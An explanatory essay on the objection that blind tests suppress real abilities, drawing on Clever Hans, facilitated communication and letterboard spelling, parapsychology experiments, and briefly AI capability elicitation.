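# The objection that blind testing suppresses genuine ability

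## What a blind test removes, and what the objection says

In a blind test, anyone who could pass on the answer, knowingly or not, does not know it. Researchers use such tests to find out whether a person or an animal can do something without help. Sometimes an ability that looked secure in everyday use disappears in a blind test, and its defenders raise the suppression objection, which is that the test destroyed the ability through stress, distrust or a broken bond. A well-recorded early example concerns a horse.

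### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, showed his horse Hans every day, free of charge, in a courtyard in the north of Berlin. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot and moving his head. When asked to add two fifths and one half, he tapped nine and then ten. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911), also lists spelling, calendar dates and the analysis of musical chords among the horse's apparent feats. Strangers got correct answers while von Osten was away, which made fraud seem unlikely. In September a panel of thirteen men, including a circus manager, announced that it had found no tricks, but it did not explain how Hans answered. Carl Stumpf, a professor of psychology in Berlin, took up that question in October, with Pfungst running the experiments.

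They first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. They showed Hans a card with a numeral that nobody else could see and asked him to tap the number, then asked again once the questioner knew it. In one run with von Osten asking, Hans tapped 14 for an 8 that von Osten had not seen, then 8 after von Osten had seen it. For a 10, he tapped 17 when von Osten had not seen the card and 10 when he had. In the addition trials, von Osten whispered one number into Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum.

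| Task | Correct when the questioner did not know the answer | Correct when the questioner knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping a numeral shown on a card | 8% of 49 trials | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pfungst also varied whether Hans could see the questioner. He fitted the horse with large blinders and had the questioner, who knew the answer, stand where Hans could hear but not see him. Hans got two answers right in 35 trials. When the questioner stepped forward to where Hans could see him despite the blinders, Hans got 89% of 56 right. In another 11 trials, it was unclear whether Hans had glimpsed the questioner, and he got 18% right. So Hans needed a visible cue from someone who knew the answer.

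Hans was responding to movements of the questioner's head. After setting a problem, the questioner bent forward slightly to look at the horse's foot, and this started Hans tapping. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans swung his foot back to rest. Pfungst estimated that von Osten's jerk was at most a fifth of a millimetre, based on recordings he later made of other people in the laboratory. Observers with stop-watches, one timing the man and one the horse, found that the head usually moved first and that the horse reacted about three tenths of a second later.

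Once Pfungst had found the signal, he could control Hans's answers. He asked Hans for 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. If Pfungst stooped to write a note, Hans began tapping without being asked anything. Hans still responded accurately to the jerk at three and a half metres but got nothing right beyond four and a half.

The horse's admirers explained the failures by saying that Hans could sense when a questioner did not know the answer, lost confidence in him and amused himself at the man's expense. Von Osten also regularly made the excuse that the horse was tired or out of sorts. These are suppression objections, and Pfungst had planned for some of them. He alternated blind and informed trials, so that fatigue, the canvas tent and the strangers inside it affected both equally. The informed trials served as a matched open condition, in which the room, apparatus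 and observers are the same as in the blind trials but the helper knows the answer. If Hans had been too tired to count, he should have failed the informed trials as well.

Alternating trials does not answer the complaint about lost confidence, because the questioner's ignorance is what differs between them. The blinder trials do answer it, because the questioner knew the number and Hans still failed when he could not see the questioner. Hans was certainly upset in those trials, since he strained to see round the blinders and fought any attempt to tie him. But wearing blinders does not explain his failure, because he scored 89% in the same blinders when the questioner stood in view.

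A later version of the objection held that the experiments had spoiled the horse's ability to think. Stumpf replied, in a report that Pfungst reprints, that Hans was still solving fractions and naming dates for von Osten before large audiences, as brilliantly as ever. Stumpf called the claim that Hans now did this by some new method a bare assertion. Von Osten had flown into a rage at the horse when the first blinder trials failed, but by the next day he believed in its intelligence as firmly as before.

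### Cues, and why careful people give them

A cue is any signal from a person or setting that carries information about the right answer. A blind test has to keep the answer from anyone who might give a cue. Dog testing has standard terms for who knows the answer. NIST's *Single-Blind Assessment/Testing*, an entry in a US government glossary of forensic terms, describes a trial in which the evaluator knows the outcome and the handler does not. NIST's *Double-Blind Assessment*, the companion entry, describes one in which neither of them knows where the target is or whether there is one, which in practice means that nobody present knows.

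The stricter rule exists because a bystander who knows the answer can cue the subject. Pfungst once asked Hans for the weekdays of fourteen dates without first working out the answers, and Hans got four right. The horse's keeper happened to be standing there and knew those four, which were all close to the day of the test. Hans stopped answering correctly when the dates were more distant.

A test can also be less blind than it looks. The blinders that von Osten first agreed to were too small, and in 39 of the 108 trials that used them, the observers could not tell whether Hans had looked around the edge. Hans got 72% of those 39 trials right. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see, which would mean that Hans did not need visual signs.

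Questioners did not have to be dishonest to cue the horse. In the laboratory, Pfungst took the horse's part, tapping with his hand while a person beside him thought hard of a number, and stopped when he saw what he took to be the signal. He tested 25 people who did not know what he was looking for. All but two made the movement, and only a few noticed themselves doing it. His explanation, which rests partly on watching himself at work with Hans, is that someone counting towards an expected number grows steadily more tense and relaxes when it arrives, and the head moves as the muscles relax. By this account, concentrating harder makes the cueing worse. Hans did answer best for people who concentrated hard on the number, and he never responded to one of the two laboratory subjects who showed no movement, a man who thought very abstractly.

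Knowing about the problem only partly prevents it. In a related experiment, people thought of words such as "up" or "left" and moved their heads or eyes very slightly in that direction. The people Pfungst told about this still found the movements very hard to hold back, and some found it almost impossible.

A questioner also conveys his expectations, whether or not they are correct. Von Osten believed that Hans heard questions as inner speech, and that ear-muffs or a placard held before the speaker's mouth would block the sound. Hans got 95% of the answers wrong in von Osten's 20 trials with the sound supposedly blocked, and every answer right in 28 trials with it supposedly getting through. Hans was failing when his master expected him to fail, though the experiment looks well controlled and its result clean. When Pfungst repeated it, Hans gave some correct answers with the sound "blocked",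 which astonished von Osten.

Specialists still run tests without blinding. Michael Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complained of having to review yet another animal study in which one experimenter prepared and presented each trial, watched the animal choose and recorded the choice. He added that he could not claim a perfect record in his own work.

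### The objection in general form

The objection failed in the case of Hans, but the idea that a test can hide a real ability is reasonable. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker actually uses it, which is subject to distraction and lapses of memory. Applied beyond language, competence is what a subject can do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. For example, a pianist with stage fright may play a sonata well at home for months, then break down in front of examiners. Nobody who has heard her at home would conclude that she cannot play it.

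The pianist's playing at home is good evidence of her competence because nobody helped her, so we can set aside her poor performance in the exam. Hans's ordinary performances were themselves in dispute. Performance can fall short of competence, as the pianist's did in the exam, but it can also far exceed it when a helper is in the room.

Nerves did lower scores in the Berlin courtyard. C. G. Schillings, an explorer who became one of the horse's chief exhibitors, got 87% correct answers in a series of 31 trials when he was at ease, and 40% in a series of 40 when he was nervous and easily distracted. Von Osten was so shaken by his first blind failures that the horse began to give wrong answers even when von Osten knew the right ones. Pfungst traced both declines to the men, whose concentration slipped and whose signals came at the wrong moment. So a test can disturb a performance even when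 there is no hidden ability behind it. This kind of disturbance also lowered scores when the questioner knew the answer, so a matched open condition would detect it.

According to the suppression objection, the subject has the ability and shows it under ordinary conditions, but the blind test removed something else the ability needs along with the cue, perhaps calm, trust or a familiar partner. The logic is sound as far as it goes. Having the ability doesn't by itself imply that the subject will pass the test. That prediction requires a further assumption, called an auxiliary assumption, such as that the subject was calm enough to respond. If the auxiliary assumption is false, a subject with the ability may fail.

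The objection's weak point is its appeal to success under ordinary conditions. That success shows the ability only if the cue was not producing the answers, which is what the blind test was set up to find out. People who think the ability never existed and defenders who blame the test both expect success while the cue is available and failure once it is removed. A failure therefore doesn't show who is right without some idea of how likely a real ability would be to fail under blind conditions.

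Blinding itself removes only somebody's knowledge of the answer. Real tests often also introduce strangers, an unfamiliar room, new apparatus and a sense of being under suspicion. Testers can avoid some of these conditions or, as Pfungst did, spread them evenly over blind and open trials. Sometimes, though, the knowledge had another effect besides supplying the cue, and then no tester can remove the cue by blinding without also removing that effect.

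### Four settings

The objection has been most persistent in assisted typing. In facilitated communication (FC), a helper supports a disabled person's hand or arm while that person types. In letterboard methods, such as the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, the helper holds the board and usually does not touch the speller. In the blind test, called a message-passing test, a tester shows the speller something the helper has not seen and asks the speller to name it. Advocates say that having to prove their competence to doubters can itself make spellers unable to find the words.

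Psychical researchers similarly claim that psi, their word for supposed telepathy, clairvoyance, precognition and mind over matter, fades under suspicion or in a dull laboratory routine. They have long known about cues. *In Dogs We Trust?* recounts how J. B. Rhine, who became the field's leading figure, examined a "mind-reading" horse called Lady Wonder in 1928 and at first believed in her, but later concluded that she was following unconscious physical signals. It also points out a difficulty peculiar to this subject, since if telepathy exists, no screen can stop an experimenter from influencing the result telepathically.

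People accept that detection dogs can smell, but dispute whether a particular dog and handler find the target by scent when the handler cannot help. Handlers object that their own unease during a blind test affects the dog. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* (Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues, 2020) also explains that when nobody present knows where the target is, nobody can promptly reward the dog for a correct find.

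In AI evaluation, the corresponding reply is that a model failed a test because the testers elicited its abilities poorly. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training to get a model's best performance. The parallel with Hans is looser here, because the model more often needs a better prompt or a tool than composure, and there may be no helper present who knows the answer. But a prompt can also contain part of the solution, which makes it unclear how much of the success is due to the model.

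## The case made by advocates of assisted typing

Advocates of assisted typing say that the helper gives a disabled person physical and emotional support, and that a blind test takes some of that support away. How plausible this is depends on what the helper does.

### How the methods work

Practitioners of FC call the helper a facilitator. In *Sound and Fury*, a strong defence of the method, Stubblefield (2011) explains that the facilitator pushes back gently as the typist's finger moves towards a key. The resistance slows impulsive jabs, stops the hand wavering sideways and helps the typist sense where the arm is. The facilitator also offers encouragement, draws wandering attention back to the keyboard and tells a typist who is struggling for a word to slow down. In *Mixed Messages*, Stock (2011) describes contact ranging from a grip on the typist's hand to a palm on the shoulder. Proponents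 encourage facilitators to reduce this contact over time.

Rosemary Crossley developed facilitated communication (FC) in Australia from 1977 with Anne McDonald, who had cerebral palsy and lived in an institution that classed her as intellectually disabled. Rosalind Oppenheim, an American mother, had discovered a similar hand-over-hand technique with her autistic child in 1960, according to *An Alternative Interpretation of Unusual Communication?*, a critic's history. McDonald used FC to sue for her release. The Supreme Court of Victoria accepted that the words were her own, partly because she had spelled out words that testers gave her while her facilitator was away. She also had an obvious physical reason for needing help to point.

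In the 1980s Crossley extended the method to autistic people, whose physical need for it was much less obvious. Douglas Biklen, a professor of special education at Syracuse University, watched her work in Melbourne and took FC to the United States in 1989. His *Communication Unbound*, published the following year, described people with severe autism who could communicate with certain facilitators and in certain circumstances. Advocates therefore described the ability from the start as one that varied with the facilitator and the setting.

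The letterboard methods began in Bangalore more than thirty years ago, when Soma Mukhopadhyay taught her nonspeaking autistic son Tito to point to letters on a board. He later wrote and typed on his own, and had published an autobiography by age eleven. They moved to the United States in the early 2000s, where she taught her technique as the Rapid Prompting Method. Elizabeth Vosseller, a former speech-language pathologist who trained under her, later founded Spelling to Communicate, which has more than 900 practitioners in 31 countries. These figures come from a New York Times story that appeared in the Oman Observer as *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026).

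The same story describes a lesson in Texas in June 2026. Mukhopadhyay held up a clear plastic alphabet board for Ally Betchan, who is 22 and does not speak, and asked her to make up a story. Betchan got stuck after two words. Mukhopadhyay sometimes tapped her thigh under the board or leaned toward a letter, and Betchan eventually spelled "caring hurts".

Practitioners say that their methods have nothing to do with FC, because nobody touches the speller's arm. But one advocate, David Kaufer, called the Rapid Prompting Method the next generation after FC on the podcast *Uniquely Human* (2026). Holding the board instead of the arm removes one way for a cue to reach the speller. The speller can still see and hear cues, and the horse Clever Hans picked up his cues just by watching a person's head.

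### A disability of movement

Advocates of both kinds of method believe that the disability affects movement rather than thought. Biklen proposed that autistic people have apraxia, a difficulty with voluntary movements, but that their understanding of language is intact. Mukhopadhyay holds a similar view and adds that their senses are overwhelmed. In her view, a partner who holds the board steadies the speller as well as helping with the movement.

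An article by Ben Crimm, a nonspeaking man who uses Spelling to Communicate, shows what this might be like. It appeared in the summer 2026 issue of *Autism Spectrum News*, which consisted mostly of articles supporting assisted typing. Crimm recalls a teacher asking him to pick out a picture of a dog from three or four animal cards. If his eyes drifted to the next card, his hand often followed. He writes that he could have named dozens of breeds, but he never got the eight out of ten correct answers he needed to move on to harder work.

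If that is right, a wrong answer may be poor evidence of what someone knows. But the theory has difficulties. Prizant (2026), in *A 30-Year Journey From Skepticism to Acceptance*, recalls sitting on a conference panel in July 1991 while teachers and clinicians testified that FC had revealed a purely physical disability in nearly everyone who tried it. The panel asked how a movement disability could explain the social difficulties of autistic people who speak fluently. Prizant, a speech-language pathologist, has since come to accept assisted typing, but the question is still a good one. Stock asks why facilitators also use FC with people who have severe intellectual disabilities and no autism, if it works by relieving apraxia in autism. *Autism Spectrum News Issue platforms FC*, a critic's reply to the 2026 issue, objects that nonspeaking autistic people routinely navigate YouTube by pushing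 and pointing. It adds that much of the testimony for "whole-body" apraxia, including Crimm's, comes through the disputed methods.

Even a correct theory of movement would not by itself explain why people fail blind tests, because typing "dog" takes the same movements whether or not the facilitator has seen the picture. Advocates must also argue that something about the test makes the movements harder or the word harder to find, and they have offered several arguments of this kind.

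### The objections to message-passing tests

Biklen and his colleague Donald Cardinal collected the case against the early blind tests in *Contested Words, Contested Science* (1997). Anxiety is a large part of it. According to Stock, FC's proponents blamed factors such as unfamiliar rooms, partitions, headphones and the very idea of a test, any of which might make people lose confidence or refuse to answer.

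The movement theory makes this argument stronger for spellers than for an ordinary nervous pupil, because someone who has to concentrate hard to control an arm has less attention left to cope with fear. Amy Laurent and Jacquelyn Fede (2026), who run an autism training organisation, quote Hari Srinivasan, a nonspeaking doctoral student in neuroscience, on the attention, planning and time that every message already takes. They conclude that arbitrary demands to communicate, such as those people make when trying to validate a method, are sure to unsettle the speller badly.

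Janie and John Burke (2026), in *Core Learning Characteristics of Autism*, give the most specific version of this objection. They argue that under intense stress, the speller loses control of the movement and follows the nearest cue, perhaps the helper's gaze or a slight tension in the helper's muscles. On this view, what early researchers took for control by the facilitator was often involuntary imitation triggered by the stress of the test.

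This would explain why some people in blind tests type what the helper saw. But accepting it means accepting that very small cues are enough to select letters, as the critic of the 2026 issue points out. Sceptics think this happens all the time, while the Burkes think it happens under stress. To decide between these views, someone would have to show that the cues stop selecting letters when the speller is relaxed. Fluent typing beside a helper who knows the answer can't show that.

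There is also some evidence that experienced spellers can cope with pressure. Crimm belongs to SEEN, a group of spellers in Philadelphia who have given almost thirty presentations in four years to audiences that include doctors and lawmakers. At least three members sit on each panel and answer questions live on letterboards or keyboards. One member says the presentations can be "extremely intimidating". These audiences are presumably friendlier than a tester, and nobody marks the answers. Still, strangers and nerves do not seem to stop these spellers, so the anxiety argument has to depend on something specific to a test, such as knowing that someone doubts them.

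Another objection is that a person can recognise a thing without being able to name it on demand. In conversation, a speaker who can't find a word can use other words instead. Arthur Schawlow, a Nobel laureate in physics whose autistic son used FC, made this point in *Whose Voice Is It, Anyway?* (Viadero, 1994), saying, "Not everyone can name things, especially under stress." He said that four unpublished studies had produced better results by letting people rehearse the task and by avoiding distractions for facilitators, such as showing them a different picture.

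Some people probably do have trouble with naming, but that trouble should not depend on what the helper has seen. In a matched open condition, the speller has to find the same word just as quickly. If the word comes only when the helper knows it, trouble with naming can't be the whole explanation. Advocates could answer that a good facilitator helps the typist find words, as Stubblefield describes. But the help she describes is telling the typist to slow down and work out what he wants to say, which a facilitator can do without having seen the picture.

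The argument from trust is harder to answer. Biklen told Viadero that facilitators must build a trusting relationship with the people they support, and Laurent and Fede likewise say that a trusted partner can offset many of the difficulties that keep a nonspeaking person from participating. Some early tests did pair people with facilitators they hardly knew. A tester can correct this by using the speller's usual partner.

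Williams, in *Falsified Incompetence and Other Lies the Positivists Told Me*, takes a stronger argument from Biklen and Cardinal. They argue that a facilitator does more than steady the arm, because the typist manages emotion and attention through their relationship. If the tester hides the picture from the facilitator, the facilitator is shut out of that relationship and can't give support in the usual way. If so, using a familiar facilitator doesn't solve the problem, because the problem comes from the facilitator not seeing the picture.

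It isn't clear how not knowing what a picture shows would stop a facilitator from being encouraging. One possibility is that the facilitator worries about failing and the typist senses it, much as von Osten's distress spoiled the horse's answers even when von Osten knew them. Biklen's account in a 1993 book, which Stock quotes, suggests another. The facilitator pulls the student's hand back after each letter and prevents obvious errors, such as repeated strikes at a key, several consonants in a row and hits on keys next to the correct ones. Anybody can spot the first two errors, but to recognize the third, the facilitator must have some idea of the intended word.

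The advocates are right that a blind test can remove part of normal practice, but Stock observes that this part lets the facilitator shape the message. She adds that if testing conditions disrupt FC so badly, it is not very dependable. The same weakness would presumably matter in a hospital or a court, where people may be frightened and strangers may question them.

Advocates also say testers give people too little practice. "You don't test reading ability two weeks after teaching them to read," Biklen told Viadero. He thought teachers should put off testing while still teaching the method, and a critic's essay, *Rationalizations Abound*, traces this advice to the guidelines in his 1990 article. Advocates say facilitators need practice too. Pascal Cheng (2026), who learned of FC in 1991, failed at it until a more experienced facilitator showed him how to support the person he was working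 with. Cheng complains that the research mostly treated all facilitation as the same and gave little weight to facilitators' training.

Biklen's comparison with learning to read is fair for beginners, and Stock agrees that a novice's failure doesn't show that the technique doesn't work. The comparison works less well for the people whose typing made FC famous, such as the students Biklen described, from whom words and sentences "seemed to virtually explode". If a child were reading whole pages aloud after two weeks of lessons, a teacher could reasonably test the child with an unfamiliar page.

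Even a fluent typist may need practice with the test itself, because they may never have had to name a picture for someone who hasn't seen it. Testers can give practice trials. Williams cites studies that did so while keeping typist and facilitator connected, and says that many more people succeeded.

The newest objection is that nobody has validated the message-passing test. Prizant argues that it does not appear in the *Mental Measurements Yearbook*, a reference work that reviews psychological, educational and vocational tests. Critics reply in *Barry Prizant and David Kaufer take on the “Naysayers” and “Haters”* that the yearbook would not be expected to include message passing, because it is not one of these kinds of test but an ordinary controlled comparison, in which the tester holds one thing constant to find out the influence of another.

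The critics are right about the yearbook, but the better question behind Prizant's complaint is whether nonspeaking people who certainly write their own words would pass a blind test. Researchers could ask autistic people who type with nobody near them to name pictures under the same conditions. If many failed, testers would have to stop treating failure as a sign that the helper is the author.

Advocates cite message-passing tests that people passed, starting with McDonald's tests in 1978 and 1979. They can consistently count the passes and distrust the failures, because stress can hide an ability but can't produce a correct description of a picture the facilitator hasn't seen. But the passes make it harder to argue that the test format causes everyone who needs a facilitator to fail.

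### The argument from history

Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia and the father of a speller, argues more generally that tests which ignore a group's developmental history can misrepresent what its members are able to do. He makes this argument in the Jaswal Lab's *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, a guide to a study he published in 2020. His main example is the work of the linguist William Labov.

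In the 1960s many psychologists believed that Black children from poor American neighbourhoods lacked language. Labov argued in *The Logic of Nonstandard English* (1969) that the interviews were at fault. In his best-known case, an eight-year-old boy in Harlem called Leon answered an adult interviewer with little more than single words. The same interviewer came back with potato chips and Leon's best friend, sat down on the floor and brought up subjects that children don't usually discuss with adults. Leon then talked freely and competed with his friend for the chance to speak.

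Jaswal also recommends a 1971 paper by the psychologists Michael Cole and Jerome Bruner, who wanted researchers to look for situations in which people use a skill before concluding that they lack it. Jaswal applies this to nonspeaking autistic people, whose experience of communication is very different from that of people who grew up talking. Naming a picture may seem simple only to people who have done it all their lives. Vosseller similarly points out that people used to dismiss the deaf as cognitively impaired.

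A comparable case comes from autism research. The Transmitter's *Standard tests underestimate nonverbal children with autism* reports a study of 30 autistic children with little or no speech. None of them could complete a standard intelligence test that relies heavily on language. Isabelle Soulières and her team gave them a picture-based test instead, and concluded that such children may have intellectual potential that others overlook or underestimate.

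These examples show that an apparently neutral test can fail a whole group of people, which is good reason to distrust a single format, especially one designed by people outside the group. But Labov both pointed out that the first interview was intimidating and drew out the missing competence in another setting, where any observer could hear that the words were Leon's. The friend's presence and the potato chips made the boy more comfortable but did not supply his words.

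In assisted typing, a comfortable setting usually means a return to a helper who knows the answer or has heard the question, so it is unclear whose competence the observer is seeing. A closer equivalent to Labov's second interview would keep the familiar room and the trusted partner, and change the task if necessary, but the partner would not know the answer. Having the person type with no helper nearby would also work.

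Jaswal fitted nine letterboard users with head-mounted eye-trackers and recorded where they looked before they pointed, in what he calls a natural, everyday setting. The Transmitter's *Debate unfurls over inclusivity and authenticity in research* reports that he avoided a message-passing test because an unfamiliar experimental setting might make the participants anxious and spoil their performance. Katharine Beals, a critic at Drexel University, asked why the same reasoning didn't apply to the headgear.

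Critics have since asked the same question about brain research. The critic of the 2026 issue describes a project in which minimally speaking people lay still in a narrow, noisy scanner. The researchers limited sessions to an hour, let participants practise and allowed relatives to hold their hands. The critic asks whether being scanned isn't at least as bad as describing a picture that the facilitator hasn't seen.

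Jaswal comes closest to answering this when he says that eye-tracking let him measure behaviour "as it occurred naturally". A defender could add that the equipment is merely uncomfortable, whereas people given a message-passing test learn that someone doubts them. This distinction is reasonable, but it narrows the objection a good deal. If people can spell fluently with a device strapped to their heads, partitions, headphones and strange apparatus are poor explanations for failure. The scanner project also shows that researchers can do a lot to make an unpleasant procedure tolerable, and they could do the same for a blind test.

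### The position in 2026

*Why we need to study assisted methods to teach typing*, an invited commentary by Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues, appeared in *Autism Research* in January 2026. It calls for new research, but not the kind sceptics have asked for. "More message passing studies are not what we have in mind," the authors wrote, as quoted in The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*. They also thought it was too early for a randomised trial.

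Their argument has shifted from authorship to teaching. Jaswal and colleagues accept that an assistant can influence the text during training, but say others have wrongly concluded that influence always occurs and that nobody learns to type alone. They want to know how successful learners became independent and which people the methods would suit. In a longer extract in Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Facilitated spelling* (2026), they report knowing nonspeaking people who now type independently and credit the assisted teaching. Becoming independent can take years, they say, because typing is complex and assistants vary widely in skill.

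A message-passing test can't show whether someone will type alone in five years. A method might even teach typing while the helper was still writing most of the messages. But those messages would not be the learner's, and families and schools act on messages as they arrive. Stock argues that a person's ability to type independently now does not establish who wrote the earlier, assisted messages.

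It is also unclear how many people learn to type independently. Mukhopadhyay puts the number at around 15 of the thousands she has trained. Critics dispute what counts as independent typing. They want to see spontaneous messages, as sophisticated as the assisted ones, typed on a fixed keyboard with the facilitator out of sight, reach and earshot. The argument continued in the journal with a letter in May from Beals, Hemsley and colleagues (2026), *Inaccurate Claims in a Recent Commentary Supporting Facilitated Communication*, and a response from Jaswal, Prizant and colleagues (2026), *Independent typers exist*.

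David Amaral, the editor who invited the commentary, is sympathetic to much of it. At a conference of autistic adults who used letterboards, tablets and keyboards, he got the impression that there was little or no manipulation, though he called this anecdotal and said he was no expert. He thinks a subset of autistic people may benefit and would like researchers to look for them using a variety of methods. But he does not share the authors' reluctance about blind tests. He told The Transmitter that message passing is "a very reasonable strategy", as long as researchers test enough people to see that it works for some and not for others.

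Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, also worries about underestimating people who understand far more than they can say. She is running blinded tests of assisted spelling.

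## The case made by psychical researchers

The podcast *The Telepathy Tapes* has linked assisted typing to psychical research by claiming that nonspeaking spellers can read minds. Psychical researchers have had their own suppression objection for much longer. In assisted typing the helper usually knows the question, and a blind test takes that knowledge away. A psi experiment has to be blind from the start, because the claim is that people can get information without any ordinary cue. So psychical researchers usually blame the conditions around the blinding, such as tension, doubt or a cold experimenter, rather than the blinding itself. Some also suspect that psi by its nature evades proof.

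The classic test uses a pack of 25 cards, five each of five symbols. The Harvard Crimson's *Parapsychology Club Starts New Telepathy Experiments* explains that someone who is only guessing will average five hits per run through the pack. In a telepathy test, a sender looks at each card out of the subject's sight. In a clairvoyance test, nobody looks at the card until the subject has guessed. Researchers group telepathy, clairvoyance and precognition together as extrasensory perception, or ESP. They call a score significantly above chance psi-hitting and one significantly below chance psi-missing, and count both as evidence of psi. "Significant" usually means that luck alone would produce such a result less than one time in twenty.

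Like other defenders, psychical researchers start from cases in which the ability seemed secure. *Extrasensory Perception* (Palmer, 1978), a long review by a parapsychologist, gives a prominent place to Hubert Pearce, a divinity student who averaged 7.5 hits per run over 37 sessions while the cards were in another building, a result that luck can't explain. The psychologist C. E. M. Hansel suggested that Pearce had slipped out and copied the cards through a window above the experimenter's door, but Palmer reports that the building's blueprints discredited the idea. People who accept results like Pearce's have to explain why so many other tests fail.

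### Mood and rapport

The mildest explanation is that relaxed, trusting subjects score better. Experimenters can test this by changing the atmosphere while keeping the controls the same, as Charles Honorton and two colleagues did in 1975. Their experimenters were friendly and supportive to half the subjects and abrupt and unfriendly to the rest. Each subject then made 200 guesses on a machine that chose its targets at random. The subjects treated in a friendly way scored significantly above chance, and the others scored significantly below it. Friendliness couldn't reveal the machine's choices, so this was a fair way to test the claim.

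Palmer describes a similar experiment from 1974, in which William Braud and a colleague had one group relax their muscles and another tense them, after telling both groups that the exercise would help. Only the relaxed group beat chance. Researchers also reported that cats' scores dropped when someone turned up a fan aimed at them or rubbed their fur the wrong way.

Other experiments went against the claim. In 1950, women tested by J. L. Woodruff scored higher when they and he felt neutral about each other than when they got on exceptionally well. Nervous candidates outscored confident ones in two of three experiments with Indian students who thought the ESP test was part of a job application. The Psi Encyclopedia's *Experimenter Effects in Psi Research*, also by Palmer, describes a 1999 experiment in which building rapport beforehand made no significant difference compared with giving instructions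 by computer.

In early experiments, high-school pupils scored better on ESP tests when they and their teachers liked each other. Several later experiments failed to confirm this, though the pooled results still supported it. The pattern did not hold for younger children or college students, and Palmer wondered whether teenage rebellion made feelings about teachers stronger. After reviewing the studies of mood, he concluded that no simple general statement about mood and ESP was possible.

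Adrian Parker's doctoral research at Edinburgh examined why some ESP experimenters succeed. In *Experimenter Effects in ESP Research*, Parker (1977) admits that he expected personal relations to be the explanation. He tested rapport, expectation, personality and the subject's state of mind, and found little evidence that any of them was decisive. This result carries some weight because Parker believed in psi and had hoped for a different answer.

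The ganzfeld experiment is the best-known attempt to create the right state of mind. The subject sits comfortably for about 20 minutes, seeing only a uniform field of light and hearing only white noise, while a sender in another room concentrates on a picture or video. The subject then tries to pick out the target from four possibilities. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. In *Why Most Research Findings About Psi Are False*, Rabeyron (2020) puts the average success rate in published work at 33%.

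That average can't show that the relaxation helps, because a comparison group might have done just as well without it. Only two of the successful early ganzfeld experiments in Palmer's review had such a group, and only one of those found a significant difference. The average is also disputed. *Does Psi Exist?* (Milton and Wiseman, 1999) pooled 30 experiments from seven laboratories that followed the same strict guidelines as Honorton's, and found no significant effect. Many parapsychologists criticised its methods and interpretation. It is hard to blame the poor results on an unpleasant atmosphere, since the procedure is designed to calm people.

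### Sheep and goats

Gertrude Schmeidler, an American psychologist, thought that subjects' belief in ESP affected their results. In 1942 she began testing psychologists and students at Harvard, using closed packs of cards kept in a separate room. Beforehand, she asked them whether they accepted that ESP was possible under the experiment's conditions. She called those who ruled it out "goats" and everyone else, including people who had doubts, "sheep".

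If belief helps, believers ("sheep") should outscore disbelievers ("goats") when both groups guess at the same kind of hidden cards under the same controls. The Society for Psychical Research's *Gertrude Schmeidler* reports that the sheep in the first experiment averaged 5.31 hits per run, while the goats averaged less than five. The usual explanation for the goats' low scores is that they unconsciously used ESP to avoid the right answers and so confirm their disbelief.

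The effect was tiny, since an average of 5.31 is about one extra hit in every 80 guesses. Schmeidler eventually reported 18 series with 1,248 subjects, not counting three series that the experimenters had stopped when the results reached significance. Stopping at that point makes a chance result look like a real effect. Sheep did significantly better in only four of the 18 series, but the pooled difference was highly significant because there were so many guesses.

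Palmer found that about a third of the attempts to repeat her procedure gave a significant result, and he thought even this figure was probably too high, because successful experiments are more likely to be published. He was more impressed that every significant difference favoured the sheep, since chance alone should have produced some that favoured the goats. But selective reporting could produce the same pattern if researchers were keener to publish the result they expected.

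Parapsychologists reply with file-drawer calculations, which estimate how many unpublished studies without significant results it would take to cancel a finding. The Psi Encyclopedia's *Sheep-Goat Effect* describes a 1993 analysis by Tony Lawrence, who pooled 73 studies with 4,500 participants and 685,000 guesses. He found an average effect size of 0.029, where zero would mean no difference, and estimated that it would take 1,726 such unpublished studies to cancel the overall finding, more than 23 for every study he included. He also found that the effect had not shrunk over 46 years and was no smaller in better studies.

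So many missing studies does seem unlikely, but this kind of calculation assumes that they would average out to no effect. If researchers mainly held back studies in which goats did better, fewer would be needed. The calculation also can't correct for choices within published studies, such as when to stop testing or which of several questions about belief to use.

A second analysis, published in 2017, covered 49 later studies and found a similar difference of 0.034, but this one was only just significant. Fiona Steinkamp had pointed out that Lawrence's analysis did not show whether sheep did well, goats did badly or both. Only low scores among goats would suggest that disbelief suppresses psi.

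Believers may also differ from doubters in other ways, so a stronger test would change what people believe. Two experiments in the 1970s told some subjects that science had verified ESP and others the opposite, and neither straightforwardly confirmed the sheep-goat effect. Two other experiments told subjects different things about whether the test itself could detect ESP, and these did confirm the effect.

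Even if disbelief does lower scores, the effect is too small to explain most failed demonstrations. It might reduce a subject's score by a fraction of a hit per run through the pack. Someone who claims to name most of the cards should still do far better than chance when doubtful and in a bad mood.

### Why some experimenters succeed

Some researchers regularly report psi and others hardly ever do, even when they follow similar procedures. The Psi Encyclopedia article on experimenter effects suggests that the best single predictor of an experiment's result is who leads it. Parapsychologists explain this in two ways.

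The first explanation is that successful experimenters treat their subjects better. In one study, students watched five-minute video clips of ten experimenters and rated the successful ones as warmer, more playful and more enthusiastic than the others. A larger study also found successful experimenters more enthusiastic and less cold, but more nervous and less poised. These ratings don't show whether enthusiasm led to success, since repeated success could also make an experimenter enthusiastic.

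If the experimenter's manner explains the results, they should depend on the person who meets the subjects. Palmer points out that in many successful experiments, assistants or students ran the sessions, yet success seemed to depend on the lead investigator. This counts against that explanation, unless successful investigators also choose or train friendly assistants.

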